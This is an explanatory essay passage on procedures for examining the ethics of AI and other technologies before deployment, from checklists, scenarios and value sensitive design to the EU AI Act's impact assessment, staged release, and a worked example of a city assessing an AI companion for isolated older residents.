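Whether a question must be examined before deployment depends on the design of the deployment as well as the subject. An AI moral adviser that gives its own opinion on eating meat can probably start in a trial with a few hundred adults while people still debate whether it should give one. If the same adviser is going into every school, someone should examine that question first, because the adviser could shape how a generation thinks about eating meat.

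Examining a question first doesn't require everyone to agree on the answer. People still disagree about euthanasia after centuries of argument, and requiring agreement would block almost everything. Sponsors can often change the plan so that a wrong answer does less damage, for example by limiting the first release to adults or by paying to keep the social club open. If they can't reduce the damage or settle the question fairly, they have good reason to hold back that part of the system.

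The rule also applies to waiting. An AI system might spot strokes on brain scans faster than the doctors on duty at night. Patients who die while a hospital studies the system suffer irreversible harm, and many are unconscious and cannot consent to the delay. The hospital could start by using the system to call a doctor sooner, with the doctor still reading every scan, and take longer to decide whether the system may ever send a patient home without a doctor reading the scan.

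## Carrying out the examination

Philosophers, engineers and lawmakers have developed several procedures for studying the questions that officials consider urgent. Most are fairly good at finding problems, but there is much less evidence that they change what companies build, and very little that they stop any project.

### Working through a checklist

Palm and Hansson (2006), in *The case for ethical technology assessment (eTA)*, proposed one of the cheapest procedures. An ethicist talks regularly with a technology's developers, from the first research until people are using the product. She learns from them how it works, and reads whatever studies exist of its likely social effects. She then compares what she has learned with nine topics, which Nielsen, Gurzawska and Brey (2015) list in *Ethical Impact Assessment and Conventional Impact Assessment*:

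1. How people spread and use information
2. Who gains power or influence over others
3. How people meet and keep in touch
4. Privacy
5. Whether the environment can sustain it
6. Having children
7. Justice, including for women and minorities
8. Relations between countries
9. Changes in what people value

The result is a list of places where the technology may conflict with accepted moral principles. Developers can use it to change the design, or pass the harder items to specialists. The ethicist doesn't try to predict the distant future, so the work takes little effort and she can repeat it as the product changes.

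Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, finds the method workable but vague. The method doesn't specify what the ethicist should find out from developers or how to analyse it, so two competent people could go through the same nine topics and report different problems. The list also leaves out autonomy, dignity and informed consent. Adding them would help, but a new technology can always raise a problem that no existing list covers.

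*Beyond checklists* (Kiran, Oudshoorn and Verbeek, 2015) raises other objections, using examples from telecare, in which nurses look after patients at a distance. An ethicist looking only for harm would notice that patients lose personal contact, but might miss the benefit that a nurse who can't see a patient is less likely to make assumptions based on age or ethnicity. A fixed list also suggests that moral standards will stay the same. But a device that tells a man with lung disease how much to exercise makes him responsible for part of his own treatment, and people may come to blame him if he ignores it.

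### Writing scenarios in which morals change

Researchers were trying to predict such changes in the 1960s. Kurt Baier and Nicholas Rescher, philosophers at the University of Pittsburgh, ran a project on how technology might alter American values by 2000 and published the results in *Values and the Future* (1969). Rescher sent experts a questionnaire about which values would gain or lose importance. In the same book, the writer Alvin Toffler proposed a new profession, the "value impact forecaster".

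A questionnaire collects experts' expectations but doesn't explain how a change would come about. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2010), in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality*, propose writing a story instead. Brey describes their three steps:

1. Describe the technology and the moral beliefs, habits and rules that it affects.
2. Collect the promises people make for it and the objections others are likely to raise, drawing on past disputes about technology. Then work out how each side would reply.
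3. Judge which outcome of the dispute is most plausible, and write the story of how people reach it.

The writers work from published research and from workshops with policy makers and other specialists. One of their own scenarios, set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030, follows how advances in molecular medicine change the rules for experiments on people.

Stories are useful for examining what *Nanotechnology and Technomoral Change* (Swierstra, 2013) calls soft impacts. Hard impacts are measurable harms that nearly everyone recognises, such as an exploding reactor. Soft impacts are changes in people's relationships, norms and aspirations. For example, clergy warned that the contraceptive pill would corrupt sexual morals. Swierstra thinks they were right that morals would change, though most of his readers don't regard the change as corruption. An examiner who judged the pill only by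 the morals of 1960 might have rejected it by a standard that her grandchildren would drop. But later generations aren't always right, since people can get used to something worse.

Brey objects that these scenarios predict which disputes people will have, but an examiner needs to know which disputes they should have. People may never argue publicly about a serious problem if it is hidden in software, and they may have a huge argument over a misunderstanding. Once a scenario is written, someone therefore has to judge whether its ending would be acceptable.

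The predictions may also be wrong. In 2009 the same three researchers described a future with a pill for obesity. Millions of people now take drugs such as Ozempic, so someone could check how accurate that scenario was. This would test the method better than writing another scenario.

### Building values into the design

Value sensitive design brings such questions into engineering. Batya Friedman of the University of Washington began developing it in the 1990s. A design team works out who the product will affect, including people who never use it, and which of their values are at stake. The team then questions or observes those people, and studies which technical features help or hurt them. It moves between these tasks as the design develops, and changes the product based on what it learns.

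In the interview *What Are We Building, and Why?* (Hendrix, 2023), Friedman gives the example of a database of people who need organ transplants. A programmer stores the names alphabetically and shows the first twenty on the screen because that is easy. Doctors tend to stop looking once they find a match, so a patient called Adams has a better chance of getting a transplant than one called Young. Friedman thinks an engineer who built such a system now would be negligent, because the problem is well known.

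To show the influence of value sensitive design, Friedman says that Microsoft has acknowledged drawing heavily on it for its AI impact assessments. This shows that the method changed the company's assessment documents, but not whether it changed any products. In 2018, Till Winkler and Sarah Spiekermann reviewed two decades of research on the method and found fewer than twenty projects that had carried out all three parts: analyzing values, studying the people affected and doing the technical work.

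Spiekermann also helped write IEEE 7000, a standard that the engineering association IEEE published in 2021. It turns similar ideas into a process that a company can document and an auditor can check. The team describes how people will use the system, then asks those affected what good or harm it could do. The questions draw on several moral theories. One, for example, is how the system would affect a user's character if everyone used it. Managers rank the values that come up, and engineers turn them into requirements. "Privacy" might become "the device deletes recordings after 24 hours unless the user saves them". The process produces a register that links each requirement to the value behind it.

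In experiments by Kathrin Bednar and Spiekermann, people who planned a product using moral theories thought of more values and risks than they did with ordinary product planning. This is encouraging, but thinking of more values and risks does not guarantee a better product. The standard also lets the company decide how to rank the values, so a firm could put convenience above privacy and still conform.

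### Asking whether to build it at all

Siffels and Sharon argue that ethics focused on design starts too late. When the Dutch government was developing its Covid app, the health ministry asked a panel of experts for an ethical analysis. The panel listed values to protect and asked when such an app would be effective. It didn't ask whether an app was the right solution, or how the problem should be described. Many people later praised the app as an ethical success because it protected privacy, although it did nothing for the overworked contact tracers it was originally meant to help.

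Peter-Paul Verbeek, lead author on that analysis, had argued together with Kiran and Oudshoorn that ethicists should accompany a technology from within instead of judging it from outside. An ethicist who works alongside engineers will notice details that an outsider would miss, but it is also awkward for her to tell them to abandon the project.

Siffels and Sharon acknowledge that value sensitive design does consider how to frame a problem, but argue that its focus on design makes it easy for a team to accept a solution someone else has already chosen. A simple safeguard would be to compare the technology with a non-technical alternative that costs the same, before any design work starts. Whoever makes the comparison should be free to recommend the alternative.

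Ethics procedures can themselves become a fix. Green (2021), in *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, calls this "ethical solutionism": people treat principles, toolkits and training as the solution to technology's harms, while leaving alone the business practices that cause many of them. Green gives the example of a group of 52 people, four of them ethicists, that advised the European Commission on AI. One of the ethicists, the philosopher Thomas Metzinger, had to draft red lines that AI should never cross, but industry representatives had them removed. The group still published ethics guidelines, which Metzinger called "lukewarm, short-sighted, and deliberately vague".

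Green also points out that companies' ethics boards lack the authority to veto projects. Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras, has such a board. In 2019 the board advised against putting face recognition on the cameras, and the company agreed. In 2022 most of the board opposed a plan for drones armed with Tasers, but Axon announced the drones anyway after a school shooting. Nine board members then resigned, and the company paused the project. In that case, the public resignations had more effect than the board's advice.

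Ethics procedures can still be useful. A simple checklist might have caught the alphabetical list of patients, and critics can quote a published assessment. But anyone shown an impressive procedure should ask which projects it has stopped or substantially changed. If the company can't name one, either none of its projects needed such changes or the procedure has no power.

### A legal duty that has not started

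The European Union's AI Act will make one kind of examination compulsory. Article 27 requires a fundamental rights impact assessment from public bodies, and from private firms that provide public services, before they first use most of the systems that the Act lists as high-risk. Banks and insurers must also do one before using AI to judge credit or to price life and health insurance. The organisation has to describe:

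- how it will use the system;
- for how long and how often;
- which groups of people the system is likely to affect;
- what harm it could do to them;
- how humans will oversee it;
- what the organisation will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain.

It then notifies a supervising authority of the results, and has to update the assessment if the facts change.

As of December 2026, this duty is law but does not yet apply. It was due to start in August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments, postponed the rules for this group of systems to 2 December 2027, as Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) explains. Systems on the market before then will be exempt unless someone substantially modifies them, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. ECNL's *AI Omnibus* warns that companies are likely to rush systems to market before the deadline.

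Lawmakers kept the assessment despite pressure to weaken or remove it, but they allowed organisations to refer to the data protection assessments they already write. EDRi worries in its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) that this could become a shortcut. A benefits office might explain carefully how it protects claimants' data but never consider whether people the system wrongly refuses can get the decision reversed.

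Nobody can yet know whether Article 27 will change anything. The closest precedent is probably environmental impact assessment, which the United States has required for major federal projects since 1970. Matthew Cashmore and colleagues reviewed the research on such assessments in 2004 and found that their influence on decisions was usually modest. In America, much of that influence comes from judges' power to halt a project if its assessment is inadequate. Article 27 requires an organisation to notify the authority, but not to wait for its approval. Most AI companions would be exempt because companionship is not on the list of high-risk uses, though a companion that judged a user's emotions from her voice might be covered.

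### Releasing in stages

Some questions are easier to answer by trying a system on a few people. On 5 October 2026, Utah began a pilot in which an AI system from Nolla Health prescribes acne treatments without a doctor's visit. The system can choose only from a short list of creams and other skin treatments. A doctor approves every prescription for the first 100 patients, according to *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions* (Becker's Hospital Review, 2026). For the next 400, doctors review the decisions afterwards, and from then on they check a weekly sample.

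These thresholds mainly test safety. If the system made a serious mistake with 1% of patients, and doctors recognised every mistake, they would have a 63% chance of seeing at least one among the first 100 patients. If the rate were 0.1%, the chance would be about 10% by the 100th patient and 39% by the 500th. So the early stages should reveal common errors but could easily miss rare ones. That seems reasonable for creams, which seldom do lasting damage, but would be too lax for heart drugs.

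The reviews work because doctors largely agree on what a bad acne prescription is, but the reviews don't test whether patients ought to have a doctor. A young man who comes about his skin may mention, on his way out, that he has stopped seeing his friends. If nobody hears this any more, patients could be worse off even if every prescription is correct. Counting patients is also a poor way to study slow changes, because a popular service could reach its 500th patient within weeks, long before anyone could tell whether people had lost the habit of talking to a doctor.

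Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, a bill in the US Congress that is not law, would require developers to get approval before they release an advanced model, according to Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026). It would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to examine models, mainly for danger, and block dangerous ones. As outlined there, the bill would not require the regulator to ask whether a companion built on an approved model displaces visits from friends, or which moral questions the model treats as settled.

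That omission is partly a good thing, because a government that could block a model over contested values could also block one whose politics it disliked. But the omission also means that someone else has to examine those values, probably the organisation that wants to use the system.

### A worked examination

Suppose a city wants to help its 3,000 most isolated residents over 75, and a company offers a talking AI companion for £400 per person per year. Before signing anything, the council gives a small team twelve weeks to examine the offer. The team reports to the full council, not to the department that would buy the companion. The figures are invented.

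The company's brochure describes the problem as a lack of "access to conversation", which makes a chatbot the obvious answer. The team instead starts by visiting 60 of the residents. Twenty are mainly stuck at home, often because of a broken lift or a cancelled bus route. Fifteen can't hear well enough to enjoy company. Another fifteen have outlived their friends and want new ones, and ten say they are happy and want to be left alone.

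The team writes this problem statement: "Most of these residents want more company than they have. We will have succeeded if, a year from now, more of them have someone to turn to and they see other people at least as often as they do today." The second sentence reflects a value choice, that a machine can't replace human contact. The team tells this to the council, which approves the statement in a public vote.

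The next step is to compare the companion with a non-technical alternative. Companions for all 3,000 residents would cost £1.2 million a year. For the same money, the city could employ 30 visitors at £40,000 each. If each visitor spent two hours a week with 15 people, they would reach 450 residents. The choice between giving a little help to everyone and a lot of help to a few is another question of values, which no study can answer. After a debate, the council decides to spend most of the money on visitors, arrange hearing tests and press landlords to mend the lifts. It also pays £120,000 to try the companion with 300 people, which leaves enough for 27 visitors.

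The team then lists the people the companion could affect. Nielsen and colleagues also describe a method called ethical impact assessment, whose checklist includes "isolation and substitution of human contact". This item prompts the team to add people who would never use the companion, such as a daughter who rings every Sunday, a neighbour who brings soup, and home-care workers whose short visits might start to look unnecessary.

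To find conflicts between values, the team describes three situations to a panel of 15 older residents, five relatives and five care workers:

- A woman tells the companion that she has fallen twice and doesn't want her son to know. The panel decides that the companion should keep her secret unless her life is in immediate danger, and that users must know this rule before they start.
- A man is tired of being told to ring his brother. The panel lets him switch the reminders off, since he understands what he is refusing.
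- A widow with dementia keeps asking when her husband will be home. The truth would make her grieve again each time, but a comforting lie would deceive someone who can't find out. The panel splits 13 to 12.

The team doesn't consider the question settled by a majority of one. The widow can't consent, so under the rule for sorting questions the team has to answer this one before release, and it keeps people with dementia out of the trial.

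Now the team writes a scenario. Today most families in the city believe they should visit their parents, and feel guilty when they don't. In 2028 a son stops his weekly calls because his mother has the companion to talk to, and his sister is furious. In 2030 the council is short of money, sees that users are satisfied, and dismisses the human visitors. By 2033 housing managers regard a tenant who refuses a companion as difficult. By 2036 most people see visiting as a kindness and no longer a duty, and some old people are relieved that nobody visits them out of guilt any more.

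The panel reads the story and discusses whether its ending would be acceptable. Several members like the idea of visits without guilt. Almost everyone objects to the dismissals and to the pressure on people who refuse. The story may turn out to be wrong, but guarding against those two developments costs little, so the team includes them in its conditions for release:

1. The 300 users are adults who can consent, and the city chooses them by lot from 600 volunteers. The other 300 go on a waiting list for a year and serve as the comparison group.
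2. Before the trial, all 600 write down which visits and calls they would be sorry to lose.
3. The council keeps paying for the human visitors, and nobody loses any service by refusing the companion.
4. The company earns the same however long people talk.
5. The company deposits enough money to run the service for six more months if it fails. In 2024 the maker of Moxie, a companion robot for children, announced that it was closing and that the robots would probably stop working, and parents had to explain this to their children.

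The written lists help with the dispute over what counts as a loss. If a man never wanted his neighbour's dutiful visits, the city won't count their end as harm. It will count a woman's loss of her sister's calls if she valued them before the trial, even if she has since got used to going without them.

The team measures success after a year, because most trials of companions have found relief just after a conversation but little lasting benefit. It also works out how small a drop in visits and calls the trial can detect. Suppose people average two valued visits or calls a week, with a standard deviation of two. With 300 people in each group, the trial would have about an 86% chance of detecting a drop of 0.5 a week. It would miss a drop of 0.2 a week about three times in four, so finding no drop would not prove that the companion has no effect on friendships.

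Finally, the team writes down which signs would lead the city to suspend or withdraw the companion, before anyone has a result to defend.

| Sign | What the city does |
|---|---|
| The companion discourages someone from seeing a friend or a doctor | Suspends that version the same day |
| Users have at least half a valued visit or call a week fewer than the waiting list | Accepts no new users, and ends the service if the company can't reverse the drop within three months |
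| More than one user in ten wants to stop but feels unable to | Limits the hours of use and orders an independent review |
| After a year, users are no more likely than the waiting list to have someone to turn to | Ends the service and spends the money on visitors |
| The council proposes to cut human visits because people have companions | Lets the approval lapse until a new examination |

Ending the service could hurt people who have become attached to it. The city therefore gives users three months' notice and starts sending a human visitor before it removes the companion. The director of public health can suspend the companion without asking the department that bought it, and only a vote of the full council can reinstate it.
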